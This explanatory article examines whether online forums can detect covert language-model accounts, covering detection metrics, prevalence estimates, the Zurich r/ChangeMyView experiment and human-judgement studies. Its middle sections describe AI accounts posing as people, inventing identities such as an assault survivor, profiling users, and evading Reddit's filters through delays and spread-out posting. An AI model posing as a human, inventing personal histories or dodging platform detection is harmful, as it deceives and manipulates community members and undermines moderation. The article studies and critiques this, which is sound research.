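# Can online communities detect covert language model participants?

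## Covert participants and how detection is measured

In online communities, people who are mostly strangers talk in writing. These communities include web forums, comment sections and subreddits, the topic boards on Reddit that volunteer moderators run. Automated accounts have taken part since the early days of social media. For a long time most of them posted fixed messages, which readers could learn to skip. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, removed that clue because they can write fluent text on request. An operator can connect a model to an account, give it an invented life story and let it answer other members at length.

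A covert participant is an account whose operator presents it as a person but uses a language model to write its posts. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2024) describes 1,140 such accounts on Twitter. They had fake personas with stolen photographs, posted text apparently generated by ChatGPT, and talked to each other.

An AI-assisted post comes from a real member who wrote or polished it with a model. A moderator of r/AskHistorians, interviewed for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), gave the example of an expert on German history who writes an answer in German and has ChatGPT translate it into English. A declared bot is automated and openly labelled, like an account that posts the forum's rules under every new thread. Reddit planned to show an "App" label on the profiles of such accounts from 31 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's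 *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). The old scripted spam bot sends prepared messages and needs no language model. Students interviewed for *User Strategies for Social Bot Detection* (Tekin, Gough and Toumazatos, 2024) had encountered accounts that offered to paint their portrait or tagged them in fake giveaways.

People call nearly all of these "bots", and researchers use the word almost as loosely. The literature review *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) found no clear definition of it. The review's list of types includes "cyborgs", accounts that a human operates some of the time and software operates the rest. The percentage of "bots" on a platform can therefore be very different from the percentage of covert participants.

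### Text, account, deception

When members argue over a suspicious post, they tend to confuse the questions of whether the text is AI-written, whether a model runs the account, and whether the account is deceiving people.

Only the covert participant gets a yes to all three questions. The German historian gets yes, no and no, because ChatGPT produced the English sentences but a person runs the account and supplies the knowledge. A labelled bot that summarises news articles with a model gets yes, yes and no. A company employee who poses as a delighted customer and types every word by hand gets no, no and yes, and testing the text will not reveal the deception.

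Even the second question has no clear answer for some accounts. Tekin and colleagues describe an earlier test in which three expert Twitter users sorted accounts into humans and bots by hand. The experts reported that the difference was "not at all clear" and that some accounts looked partly automated and partly human.

Detection methods can be divided in a similar way. The survey *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) distinguishes three kinds. Content-level detection looks for stylistic traces in the writing, account-level classification uses profile data and history, and campaign-level discovery looks for groups of accounts acting together. Someone still has to compare the result with how the account presents itself and what the community expects of its members. A text classifier (software that scores how likely a text is to come from a language model) can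 be right about the historian's answer without that being a reason to ban the historian.

### Who can see what

A member sees posts, plus whatever profile and posting history the site makes public. A moderator also sees members' reports and the content that moderators or filters have removed. The company that runs the platform sees devices, network connections and the timing of every action, including attempts to post that never appear on the site. Members and moderators could not have compiled the platforms' counts of blocked activity. Fortune (2026) reported that a LinkedIn executive told users the company blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day. Reddit's systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026).

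The language model's provider has the operator's prompts, which are evidence the platform lacks. In them, the operator may have explicitly told the model to pose as a nurse from Ohio, for example. But the provider often cannot tell where the text is posted, and an operator who runs a downloaded model on a private machine leaves no prompts with any provider.

Outside researchers mostly have the same information as community members, but in bulk, and they have less of it than they used to. Platforms have restricted access to their data since 2022, so most figures now come from the platforms themselves or from security vendors, according to Target Internet's *Social media spam bots and fake engagement*. Tekin and colleagues note that BotOrNot, a public website that scored Twitter accounts, depended on Twitter's data feed and closed in 2023.

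### Scoring a detector

Suppose a forum has 100 accounts, of which 10 are covert participants, and a detector flags 17.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert participants | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Human members | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The usual measures all come out of this table, except the last:

- Base rate: the share of accounts that are covert participants before anyone applies a test. Here 10 of 100, or 10%.
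- Recall: the share of covert participants that the detector finds. 8 of 10, or 80%.
- False positive rate: the share of human members that it wrongly flags. 9 of 90, or 10%.
- Precision: the share of flagged accounts that really are covert participants. 8 of 17, or 47%.
- Accuracy: the share of all accounts that it sorts correctly. 8 plus 81 of 100, or 89%.
- F1: a single number that combines precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here 0.59. It is high only when both are high.
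- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve): the chance that the detector gives a random AI case a higher score than a random human one.

Accuracy is the figure most likely to mislead. A detector that never flagged anyone would find no covert participants, but it would be 90% accurate on this forum, one point better than the detector in the table. Precision matters more to a banned member, and it falls as covert participants become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

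The table lists verdicts, but AUROC is calculated from scores. Most detectors give each text or account a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which it is flagged. Raising the threshold flags fewer human members but misses more covert participants. AUROC does not depend on the threshold. This forum has 10 × 90 = 900 possible pairs of one covert participant and one human member, and an AUROC of 0.9 means that the covert participant scores higher in 810 of them, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but a moderator has to use a single threshold, and a detector with a high AUROC may still miss most covert participants when the threshold is strict enough that almost no humans are flagged.

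These numbers also depend on the cases used in the test. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* argues that standard bot benchmarks give inflated results because they draw their human accounts at random, and such accounts usually post little. It proposes testing against "active-benign" users, who post as often as bots but show no signs of coordination. These are the members a real forum is most likely to accuse by mistake.

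### The covert participants nobody counts

Recall is the share of all covert participants that a method detects, so calculating it requires knowing how many there are. The table gives that number as exactly 10, but no one knows it for a real forum, because a covert participant that succeeds is never reported or removed and is counted as human. Researchers can therefore measure recall only on accounts whose origin they already know.

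Researchers can know that a language model runs an account if they deployed it themselves. The University of Zurich confirmed one such experiment, with chatbots in subreddits, as Ho (2025) reported for the *Washington Post*. Other accounts disclose that they are bots. Yang and Menczer note that several earlier detection studies relied on the same 23 self-disclosed Twitter bots, some of which used techniques much older than ChatGPT. Still others are exposed when an operator's plans become public or an account posts a chatbot's error message by mistake. Operators who disclose their bots have little to hide, and those who expose them by accident are careless, so researchers learn little from either group about competent operators who want to stay hidden. Yang and Menczer found the botnet they studied by using heuristics, or rules of thumb for spotting suspicious accounts, and then checking the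 results by hand, so its 1,140 accounts are only those the heuristics could detect.

Removal figures have the same defect. Digg, a news-sharing site, relaunched publicly on 14 January 2026 and shut down two months later. TechSpot reported that its operators had underestimated how many AI agents and automated accounts would arrive. In a letter reproduced in 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down again, pledges to return again*, the chief executive put the number of banned accounts in the tens of thousands. That figure covers only the accounts Digg caught, which could be nearly all of the automated accounts on the site or a small part of them.

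Estimates of the share of accounts that are bots can vary widely. In 2022, Twitter estimated that false or spam accounts made up under 5% of the daily users it could show advertising to, according to Target Internet. An outside study from the same year, cited by the University of Washington, estimated that between a third and two thirds of accounts were bots. Wang and Lin (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, cite an estimate that 9% to 15% of active accounts have bot-like characteristics. These figures differ partly because they count different things, but without a list of the real bots to check against, nobody could show which was closest.

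Even posts treated as human-written may include some AI-written ones. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran 59,947 Reddit posts through a classifier, which flagged 1.7% of them as AI-generated (1.9% of the posts from likely autistic writers and 1.5% of the rest). If people wrote every post, 1.7% is the false positive rate, but if some are AI-written, the true rate is lower. Using only posts from before 2020 would have removed most of the doubt. The older part of the collection had its own limitations, so the researchers kept the newer posts and recorded whether each post was from before 2020.

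### How much forum text is AI-written

The AI share of a large body of text is easier to estimate than the status of any single item in it, because errors that ruin a verdict on one post can be subtracted from a total. Go back to the forum of 100 accounts and suppose that the investigator knows only that the detector flagged 17%, and that its recall is 80% and its false positive rate 10%. Then

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate) = (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10,

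which is the right answer, although the investigator still cannot say which of the 17 are innocent. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) used a different statistical method to the same end. It estimated that models had substantially modified or produced between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for several AI conferences, and it found trends too faint to show in individual reviews.

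Two measurements of the public web in summer 2026 show how much the corrections matter. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran English-language pages through a detector called Open Pangram and reported the share it flagged, 10%. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used the same web archive and detector, plus a second detector. They corrected for both kinds of error, using pages from before 2022 to learn how often the detectors flag human writing, and weighted the sample to match the whole archive. Their estimate was about 24%. The first study's restriction to English does not explain its lower figure, because the second study found more AI text on English pages than on others.

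For forums, the best recent figure comes from Pangram Labs, the company behind that detector. Its browser extension scans what users scroll past, and the company analysed about a million posts from users who agreed to share their results. PPC Land's account of the July 2026 data reports that 4.4% of the Reddit items were AI text. The share was 11.6% for top-level posts, which open a thread, while 98.1% of replies were human. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives 3% for Reddit items of 50 to 250 words and 13% for longer ones. Among items of similar length, top-level posts were still about five times as likely as replies to be AI-written.

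Pangram puts its false positive rate at one in 10,000. If that holds for Reddit, false alarms account for fewer than 40 of the roughly 16,000 Reddit items behind the 4.4%, and the main uncertainties are how much AI text the detector missed and whose browsing was sampled. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the data is probably a lower bound, since people who install such an extension are more likely to block or mute AI posters (*LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*). That seems plausible, though people curious about AI text might also go looking for it. The sample also leaves out everything under 50 words, which excludes much of the ordinary conversation on a forum.

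The 4.4% figure is good evidence that Reddit's readers regularly see AI text and that it is concentrated in posts that start threads. It is poor evidence about covert participants, because the historian's translated answer and an invented persona's confession each count as one item. The share of members who post AI text can also differ from the share of items that contain it. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) studied 51 subreddits from 2022 to 2024 and traced all the machine text it detected to about 2% of active users.

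La Cava and colleagues found only a marginal amount of machine-generated text overall, with peaks of up to 9% in some communities in some months, and they don't claim to measure its exact prevalence. They counted only comments of at least 250 tokens (word fragments) that scored 0.99 or more out of 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 doubled the estimate. Some of the text they flagged on r/teenagers predates ChatGPT. They attribute it to earlier text generators, but the posts were repetitive and lacked punctuation, so careless writing by teenagers also seems a possible explanation.

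*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) applied the detection tool Fast-DetectGPT to 223,775 Reddit comments and found that it could reliably recognise the output of only one model there, OpenAI's GPT-4o. If a covert operator filled a thread with comments from a different model, the tool might classify most of them as human.

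## The ChangeMyView experiment and other secret deployments

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich ran covert language model participants on r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit with almost 4 million users. Afterwards the team gave the moderators a list of its accounts. Outsiders therefore know how many there were, which is rare, and can ask how many anyone detected.

On r/ChangeMyView, members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The poster awards a delta (∆) to anyone whose reply changes their mind, and the subreddit records these awards. Every direct reply to the opening post must challenge some part of the view, so readers expect long, confident disagreement from strangers.

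### How the accounts worked

The researchers described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract that they circulated without their names. They assigned posts at random to three conditions:

- Generic: the models saw only the post's title and text.
- Personalization: the models also received a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
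- Community Aligned: the replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned (trained further) on past comments that had earned deltas.

For Generic and Personalization the team used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. A new post then went through these steps:

1. A model discarded the post if answering it required knowledge of anything after December 2023, the earliest date at which the models' training data ended.
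2. The software picked a condition at random, balancing the groups by topic and by how hard the posts were to read.
3. For Personalization only, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the five attributes.
4. The models wrote 16 candidate replies.
5. A model acting as judge compared the candidates in pairs, knockout style, until one was left.
6. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about a quarter of an hour and never less than ten minutes.

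A team member also read every comment before it went up. The stated purpose was to keep out harmful content, but this review would also have caught the most obvious giveaways, such as a chatbot's refusal. So the experiment tested a small, supervised operation and can't show how well thousands of unsupervised accounts would avoid detection.

### How often the comments won a delta

| Condition | Share of comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
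|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| Generic | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| Community Aligned | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Human baseline | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

The baseline covers direct replies by human members, and a reply counts as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the thread beneath it. The researchers also compared the conditions with individual members who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalization condition would have ranked in the 99th percentile of those members.

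Profiling the posters made almost no measurable difference, since the intervals for Personalization and Generic are nearly the same. Training on the community's own winning comments seems to have hurt performance, as Community Aligned did about half as well as the other two. The researchers do not explain this in the abstract.

These rates rest on fewer than half of the posts. The team commented on 1,061 posts, then discarded every post that somebody later deleted, which left 478. If posters who felt beaten, or annoyed, were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining sample is skewed. A rough calculation limits the damage. The intervals are about as wide as they would be with 160 posts in each condition, and the rates would then imply some 70 deltas. Even if the comments on the 583 discarded posts had earned nothing, the overall rate would be 70 ÷ 1,061, or 6.6%, still more than twice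 the human baseline. (The researchers do not say whether they removed deleted posts from the baseline too.)

It is less clear what the accounts were better at. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quoted a planned prompt that allowed the models to make up a persona and share details of its past experiences. As Willison pointed out, the result might mean that debaters who can invent personal stories beat those who stick to their real lives, whether a person or a model does the writing. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, added that the team did not control for other bots, so in some threads a language model may have been persuading another language model.

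Later experiments make the persuasion result more believable. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI systems against professional canvassers and champion debaters in almost 19,000 conversations, and the AI systems won reliably. The experiments also make the result less alarming, because the AI systems' advantage seemed to come from producing a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could tie with it.

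Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. These participants knew they were talking to a chatbot but not what its aim was, whereas posters on r/ChangeMyView had asked for persuasion but did not know a machine was supplying it. The Zurich rates are therefore probably a poor guide to persuasion on forums where nobody has asked for it.

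### What the members noticed

According to the researchers, members "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the accounts' comments. The press generally took this to mean that nobody could tell. But the researchers describe no systematic search for such concerns, and for several reasons they might have missed some, or members might have kept them private.

Few members had much chance to become suspicious. Ho reports in the *Washington Post* that the accounts made 10 to 15 posts a day, out of about 7,000 on the whole subreddit. That must be the combined figure for all the accounts, because 10 to 15 posts a day from each would have produced many times the known total. The accounts therefore wrote about 0.2% of the subreddit's comments.

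Members who suspected that an account was a bot may also have had a reason not to say so in the thread. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators' announcement of the experiment, opens by clarifying that the subreddit's Rule 3 did not stop members from discussing the fake AI accounts named in that post. This implies that accusing someone of being a bot in an ordinary thread could break the rule.

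Members could still privately report comments they suspected were AI-generated. In their announcement, the moderators don't mention any earlier reports about the accounts or say that they looked for any.

The researchers' observation has some merit. Some of the accounts stayed active for months and collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, which would have been difficult if many readers had taken them for bots. The silence is good evidence that no member managed to get the accounts stopped, but it doesn't reliably show how many members had doubts. Researchers have to ask readers directly to find that out, as they do in controlled tests.

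### What Reddit's filters caught

Reddit was better than its members at detecting the accounts, at least at first. According to Ho, the researchers said that they had tried to launch 34 accounts and that Reddit shadowbanned 21 of them within two weeks, making their posts invisible to everyone else.

Reddit caught 21 of these 34 accounts, a recall of 62%. It caught all 21 in the first fortnight, and apparently none of the remaining 13 in the months that followed. The moderators still listed those 13 as active on 26 April 2025, after the researchers had identified them.

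Nobody outside Reddit seems to know why the company caught some accounts and missed others. The moderators wrote that Reddit's administrators had removed accounts for violating the terms of service, but did not say which term. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, wrote that the company had been "able to detect many of these fake accounts" but did not explain how. Alpert and Adams call the survival of the other 13 an unanswered question.

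The timing makes it seem likelier that Reddit caught accounts because of how the team had created or connected them than because of what they wrote, but only Reddit could confirm that. New accounts have little history, and the accounts that survived were presumably posting text from the same pipeline. If the writing had been the trigger, Reddit would probably have kept catching accounts as more of it appeared.

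Lee also said that Reddit did not know about the experiment until it was over. This is consistent with the removals if Reddit handled the 21 accounts one by one, as ordinary spam, and never linked them to each other or to the accounts it did not remove.

According to their own announcement, the moderators learned of the experiment from a message that the researchers sent them, and the researchers also gave them the list of accounts. This contradicts Alpert and Adams, who suggest that a thorough investigation by the moderators brought the accounts down. Tom Bartlett, who covered the story for *The Atlantic*, said in an interview transcribed in Alabama Public Radio's *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI* (2025) that without the researchers' disclosure, "I don't think any of us would know."

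### How many comments there were

Published totals differ. The researchers' abstract covers 1,061 posts. Ho, citing the moderators, gives about 1,700 comments, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. After the disclosure, Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of 1,532 comments.

The figure of 1,061 comes from the abstract, which the researchers wrote while the experiment was still running, and counts posts that the team replied to on r/ChangeMyView. The archive spans 1,515 threads in five subreddits, so it includes activity that the abstract leaves out.

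The archive has 251 fewer comments than the press total. Follow-up replies can't explain the gap, because the archive already includes them and has only 17 more comments than threads. The most likely explanation seems to be that some comments disappeared before anyone saved them. The moderators had warned that Reddit might remove the accounts at any time, and the archive covers 33 accounts, one fewer than the researchers had launched. No one has published a list that would settle the question.

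Only 13 accounts escaped the shadowbans, so Reddit had shadowbanned about 20 of the 33 in the archive. Members could not have seen anything those accounts posted after their bans. These hidden comments are probably a small part of the total, since the other 13 accounts, posting 10 to 15 times a day between them, would have produced 1,200 to 1,800 comments in four months.

### Patterns in the archive

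In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label each of the 1,532 archived comments for claims about identity, appeals to authority, and agreement or disagreement with the other person.

In 42.9% of the comments, the account invented an identity or experience for itself. The Decoder reports that an account called flippitjiBBer claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, and that another, amicaliantes, claimed to have worked as a surrogate mother when arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy. In 46.1% of the comments, the account referred to the other person's identity or to a social group, such as teenagers or Europeans. Two thirds of the comments did at least one of these things.

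The comments were also similar in length, with a median of 226 words and the middle half between 200 and 256. Three quarters cited an outside source such as a law or a study, 64.7% appealed to experience, and 93.3% contained some form of disagreement.

For comparison, Jaidka and Ahmed used earlier studies of human comments on the same subreddit. Most of those comments made no appeal to authority. When people did make one, they relied on experience more often than on outside sources, and they agreed about as often as they disagreed. Jaidka and Ahmed call the differences the covert accounts' "discursive signature."

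That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The human comments came from different threads, and Jaidka and Ahmed say that a comparison within the same threads is still needed. The difference in how often the two groups disagreed is the least convincing part. The Zurich accounts mostly replied directly to opening posts, where the rules require a challenge, so people replying directly to those posts would also disagree nearly every time.

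The labels are probably accurate enough to support broad conclusions. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors. They relied on an earlier validation of the same scheme for the authority and disagreement labels.

#### Could a member have seen any of this?

Online communities mostly cannot detect covert language model participants. In the ChangeMyView experiment, a reader who opened a thread would normally have found one comment from the experiment's accounts, of ordinary length, disagreeing with the poster. More than half of the comments contained no invented identity. The identities claimed in the rest could easily have been true, because r/ChangeMyView has members who have survived assaults or worked in shelters.

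The narrow range of lengths and the high rate of outside sources are noticeable only when someone compares many comments, since a single comment has only one length and citing a study is unremarkable.

Some arithmetic shows how little such a clue is worth on its own. About 75% of the covert comments cited an outside source. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 25% of human comments do as well. With a base rate of 0.2%, the chance that a comment citing a source comes from one of the accounts is

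0.002 × 0.75 ÷ (0.002 × 0.75 + 0.998 × 0.25) = 0.006,

or about one in 170. If only one human comment in 100 cited a source, the chance would still be just 13%.

A member who opened an account's profile could have seen more, including a run of comments of similar length and perhaps contradictory life stories. Jaidka and Ahmed counted identities by comment rather than by account, so their figures do not show how often identities conflicted within an account. This would be worth checking, because ordinary members can find such conflicts without special software.

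It is also impossible to tell from the archive whether the fine-tuned model was harder to spot than the others, because the public release does not show which model or condition produced each comment.

### The dispute over consent

The researchers admitted breaking the subreddit's rule against undisclosed AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. According to Ho, they said that people who have agreed to take part in a study, often for money, behave differently from people who don't know someone is trying to persuade them, and that real manipulators would not ask for consent either. They added that posters on r/ChangeMyView invite counterarguments, that a person had checked every comment, and that the number of comments was negligible compared with the subreddit's normal traffic.

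The university at first largely agreed. In a reply that the moderators quoted, it said that the project "yields important insights" and that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal, so suppressing publication would be disproportionate. It also told the moderators that the principal investigator had received a formal warning.

The researchers had told the moderators that the university's review board had approved the study. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the ethics committee had considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the team did not comply with the rules. The moderators also objected that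 the researchers had switched from the planned values-based arguments to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

The moderators mainly objected that the team had experimented on people without their consent and had searched those people's posting histories for personal details to do so. They did not think the results required this. They noted that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView, without posting anything to the live forum. They also feared that publication would reward the team and encourage others to run similar experiments.

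Several research ethicists took their side. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried more about the community, and asked whether its members would still trust that they were talking to people. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that deception can be justified in research of high social value, but that informed consent has become a cornerstone of research ethics because it respects people's autonomy.

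The experiment's material contradicts some of the researchers' assurances. In a statement quoted in a report held by the AI Incident Database, they wrote that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", but The Decoder found that one account had argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. The prompt for the profiling model, which 404 Media reproduced, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

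The best argument for the experiment, which the researchers barely made, may be that only a real deployment, or at least an exercise that the platform has agreed to, can test whether a live community, its moderators and the platform's filters would notice that a language model was writing. A downloaded copy of a forum is enough to study whether a comment is persuasive. But the Zurich team treated detection as a side issue, described no systematic way of recording suspicions and apparently never learned why Reddit had banned most of its accounts. The experiment therefore subjected members to a live test but produced little of the knowledge that only such a test can provide.

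### What has happened since

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the community about the experiment on 26 April. Two days later Lee called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", announced formal legal demands and said that Reddit had banned all the accounts. The university then told reporters that the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish. In early May the researchers apologised and promised not to repeat the experiment.

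The legal threat does not seem to have led to a public court case. Jaidka and Ahmed's 2026 summary of the aftermath includes the bans, the removal of the draft and the formal warning, but no lawsuit. They still describe the researchers as not publicly identified. The university's ethics committee said it intended to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities itself before an experiment begins.

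The results spread even though the researchers did not publish them. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the abstract after the researchers closed access to theirs, and other researchers now cite it.

A Reddit spokesperson said the company had refined its automated tools to detect similar cases, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported that by late May 2025 Reddit was also doing more to verify that users are human. Neither statement came with figures, so we can't tell whether Reddit would catch the 13 surviving accounts today.

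### How other deployments came to light

In earlier cases, people detected the accounts because they posted too much or too fast. In October 2020, an account called thegentlemetre spent about a week answering questions on r/AskReddit with text from GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. Philip Winston, a software engineer, became suspicious because the account posted answers several paragraphs long within seconds of a question appearing. He traced the style to Philosopher AI, a website built on GPT-3. The decisive evidence came from the site's developer, who confirmed the link and blocked the account's access, and the posts stopped.

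In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned an openly available model on several years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, and let it post there thousands of times. The board marks each post with the flag of the country it appears to come from. Users noticed a flood of posts under the Seychelles flag and argued about whether a bot or a group of people was behind them until Kilcher explained it in a video. Because Kilcher had downloaded the model, no provider could check its records for the source of the posts, as Philosopher AI's developer had done.

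The Zurich accounts offered neither clue. They waited before replying, and they spread a dozen or so comments a day over 13 names.

For *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025), researchers ran an AI commenter on YouTube whose profile described it as an AI agent that checks facts and starts debates. YouTube removed many of its first comments, and the researchers suspected that the links in them or the disclosure that it was a bot had triggered the spam filter. One viewer answered a comment with "CHATGPT" and laughing emojis and left the conversation. Because the bot was declared, that reply is weak evidence about whether readers can detect covert ones. But if the disclosure did trigger the filter, an operator who hides the automation may get more comments through than one who admits to it.

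Secret experiments on Reddit continued after the Zurich case. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes automated accounts that gave awards to Reddit users. Some profiles identified the account as a bot, while others, run by the same software, claimed to belong to "a longtime fan and lurker". These accounts did not hold conversations, so they are not covert participants in the full sense, but the method of disclosure was similar to that in the Zurich case. The researchers did not ask for consent and considered it unworkable to contact each recipient afterwards, so they planned to list the accounts in a single post on r/all, Reddit's site-wide feed, once the study was published. Recipients would learn that a supposed fan was a bot only if they saw that post.

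## How well individual readers recognise AI-written posts

No one asked the members of r/ChangeMyView whether they suspected that some comments were AI-written, but researchers have tested thousands of readers' ability to recognise AI-written text in controlled studies. Most readers do only slightly better than guessing on forum-style text. Some people who use language models for writing every day do far better on long articles, though that skill may not extend to three-sentence comments.

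### What a reader has to go on

Someone who sees a single post has little evidence except its wording. Readers mostly go by its tone, mistakes, length and personal details, and by how well it fits the thread.

Stiff, polite prose is the clue people mention most. Chatbots tend to write that way by default, but an operator can change this with a sentence of instructions, and plenty of people write formally. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked readers to guess who had written the abstracts of research papers. One reader thought a human-written abstract was by someone whose first language wasn't English, then decided from its structure that it might be by a language model.

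Grammatical mistakes have misled readers too. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) examined how people judge self-presentations, short texts in which people describe themselves online. Readers were 5% more likely to call a text AI-generated if it had grammatical problems, although such texts were 15% less likely to be AI-generated. Today's readers have probably learned that chatbots spell well, but that doesn't help them much in judging a careful human writer or a model instructed to make typos.

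Length was once a good clue that a text was AI-written. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4 wrote longer answers to questions about short stories than people did. GPT-5 didn't write longer answers than people, but readers still treated length as a sign of AI.

The 2022 research on self-presentations found that readers took first-person speech and mentions of family as signs of a human author, though neither had any significant connection with who wrote the text. The Zurich accounts on r/ChangeMyView often posted invented personal experiences, so a reader who relied on such details would have mistaken those accounts for people.

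A model that receives the whole thread seldom misses its point, so readers can't often identify one by looking for replies that do. Too much agreement may be a better sign, since chatbots tend to agree with people, but it would not have helped readers identify the Zurich accounts, which nearly always disagreed.

### The Collective Turing Test

In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written messages. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, applied this idea to whole Reddit threads. They took real threads from December 2023 on topics such as food, relationships and sports, and kept the reply structure and approximate length of each comment. A language model then rewrote the comments one at a time, given the opening post and the comments generated so far. GPT-4o wrote one set of threads, and Llama 3 70B, a Meta model that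 anyone can download, wrote another. The researchers told the models to behave like Reddit users but gave them no personas or examples.

In May 2025, participants saw the real and generated versions of a thread side by side, in Reddit's layout and with the same usernames and profile pictures. They had to pick the human one. Excluding people who failed attention checks left 1,205 judgements from 203 participants.

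The participants were right 61% of the time. They did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Llama 3 (56%), a smaller, free model. The researchers suggest that Llama sounds less polished because Meta probably trained it on more social media conversation, and because OpenAI tunes GPT-4o to be a safe commercial assistant.

Readers did not get steadily better at recognising AI-written comments as threads got longer. The researchers had expected more comments to give readers more chances to notice something odd, so they showed threads of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments. Only the eight-comment threads were significantly easier than a single comment, and at 16 comments accuracy fell back towards chance. Readers may have got tired. The peak at eight could also be a fluke, because the study compared so many lengths.

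#### What the best judges noticed

The researchers asked everyone how they had spotted the AI threads, then analysed the answers of the 58 participants who had got at least 80% right. Most of these answers (82.5%) mentioned style, about half mentioned content, and 17.5% mentioned format. The paper's table gives these as the commonest specific cues:

- formal, over-polished or robotic writing: 49.1%
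- few typos and little slang: 21.1%
- too much agreement and too little personality: 19.3%
- over-explaining: 15.8%
- politeness, repetitive language and the length of the comments: 14% each

(The paper's text contradicts the table by giving 49.1% for tone, meaning a lack of sarcasm, irony or humour. The table has 12.3% for that.)

The complaint about length is odd because the researchers had asked the models to match the human word counts. Either the models exceeded the target or their comments only felt longer, which the researchers think could happen if the comments conveyed less in the same number of words.

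It's also doubtful that these 58 people were especially good judges. Nearly everyone judged six pairs, so scoring 80% meant getting at least five right. If all 203 participants had had the same 61% chance of judging each pair correctly, about 51 would have reached that score by luck. The list is therefore a fair guide to what people say they look for, but only weak evidence about what helps them recognise AI-written posts.

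#### Why a forum is harder

The participants had an easier job than a forum member does. They knew that exactly one of the two threads came from a model, and they could compare it with a human discussion of the same post. The model also wrote every comment in the generated thread, whereas a covert model on a forum may be one participant among dozens of people.

Getting 61% of pairs right amounts to an AUROC of about 0.61. This can be roughly converted into detection rates using the usual textbook assumption that readers' impressions of human and AI threads follow two bell curves of equal width. A reader with this AUROC who wrongly flagged 10% of human threads as AI would catch only about 19% of the AI threads. A reader who wrongly flagged just 1% would catch about 3%.

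### The Notre Dame studies and what came after

An earlier University of Notre Dame study, *AI Among Us*, let 36 people talk to bots before judging them. They discussed politics on a private server of Mastodon, a social network that anyone can host. GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 took turns over three four-day rounds, and each model played ten personas. The participants knew that there were bots, but not how many. They were wrong 58% of the time about whether an account was a bot or a person, and the choice of model made little difference.

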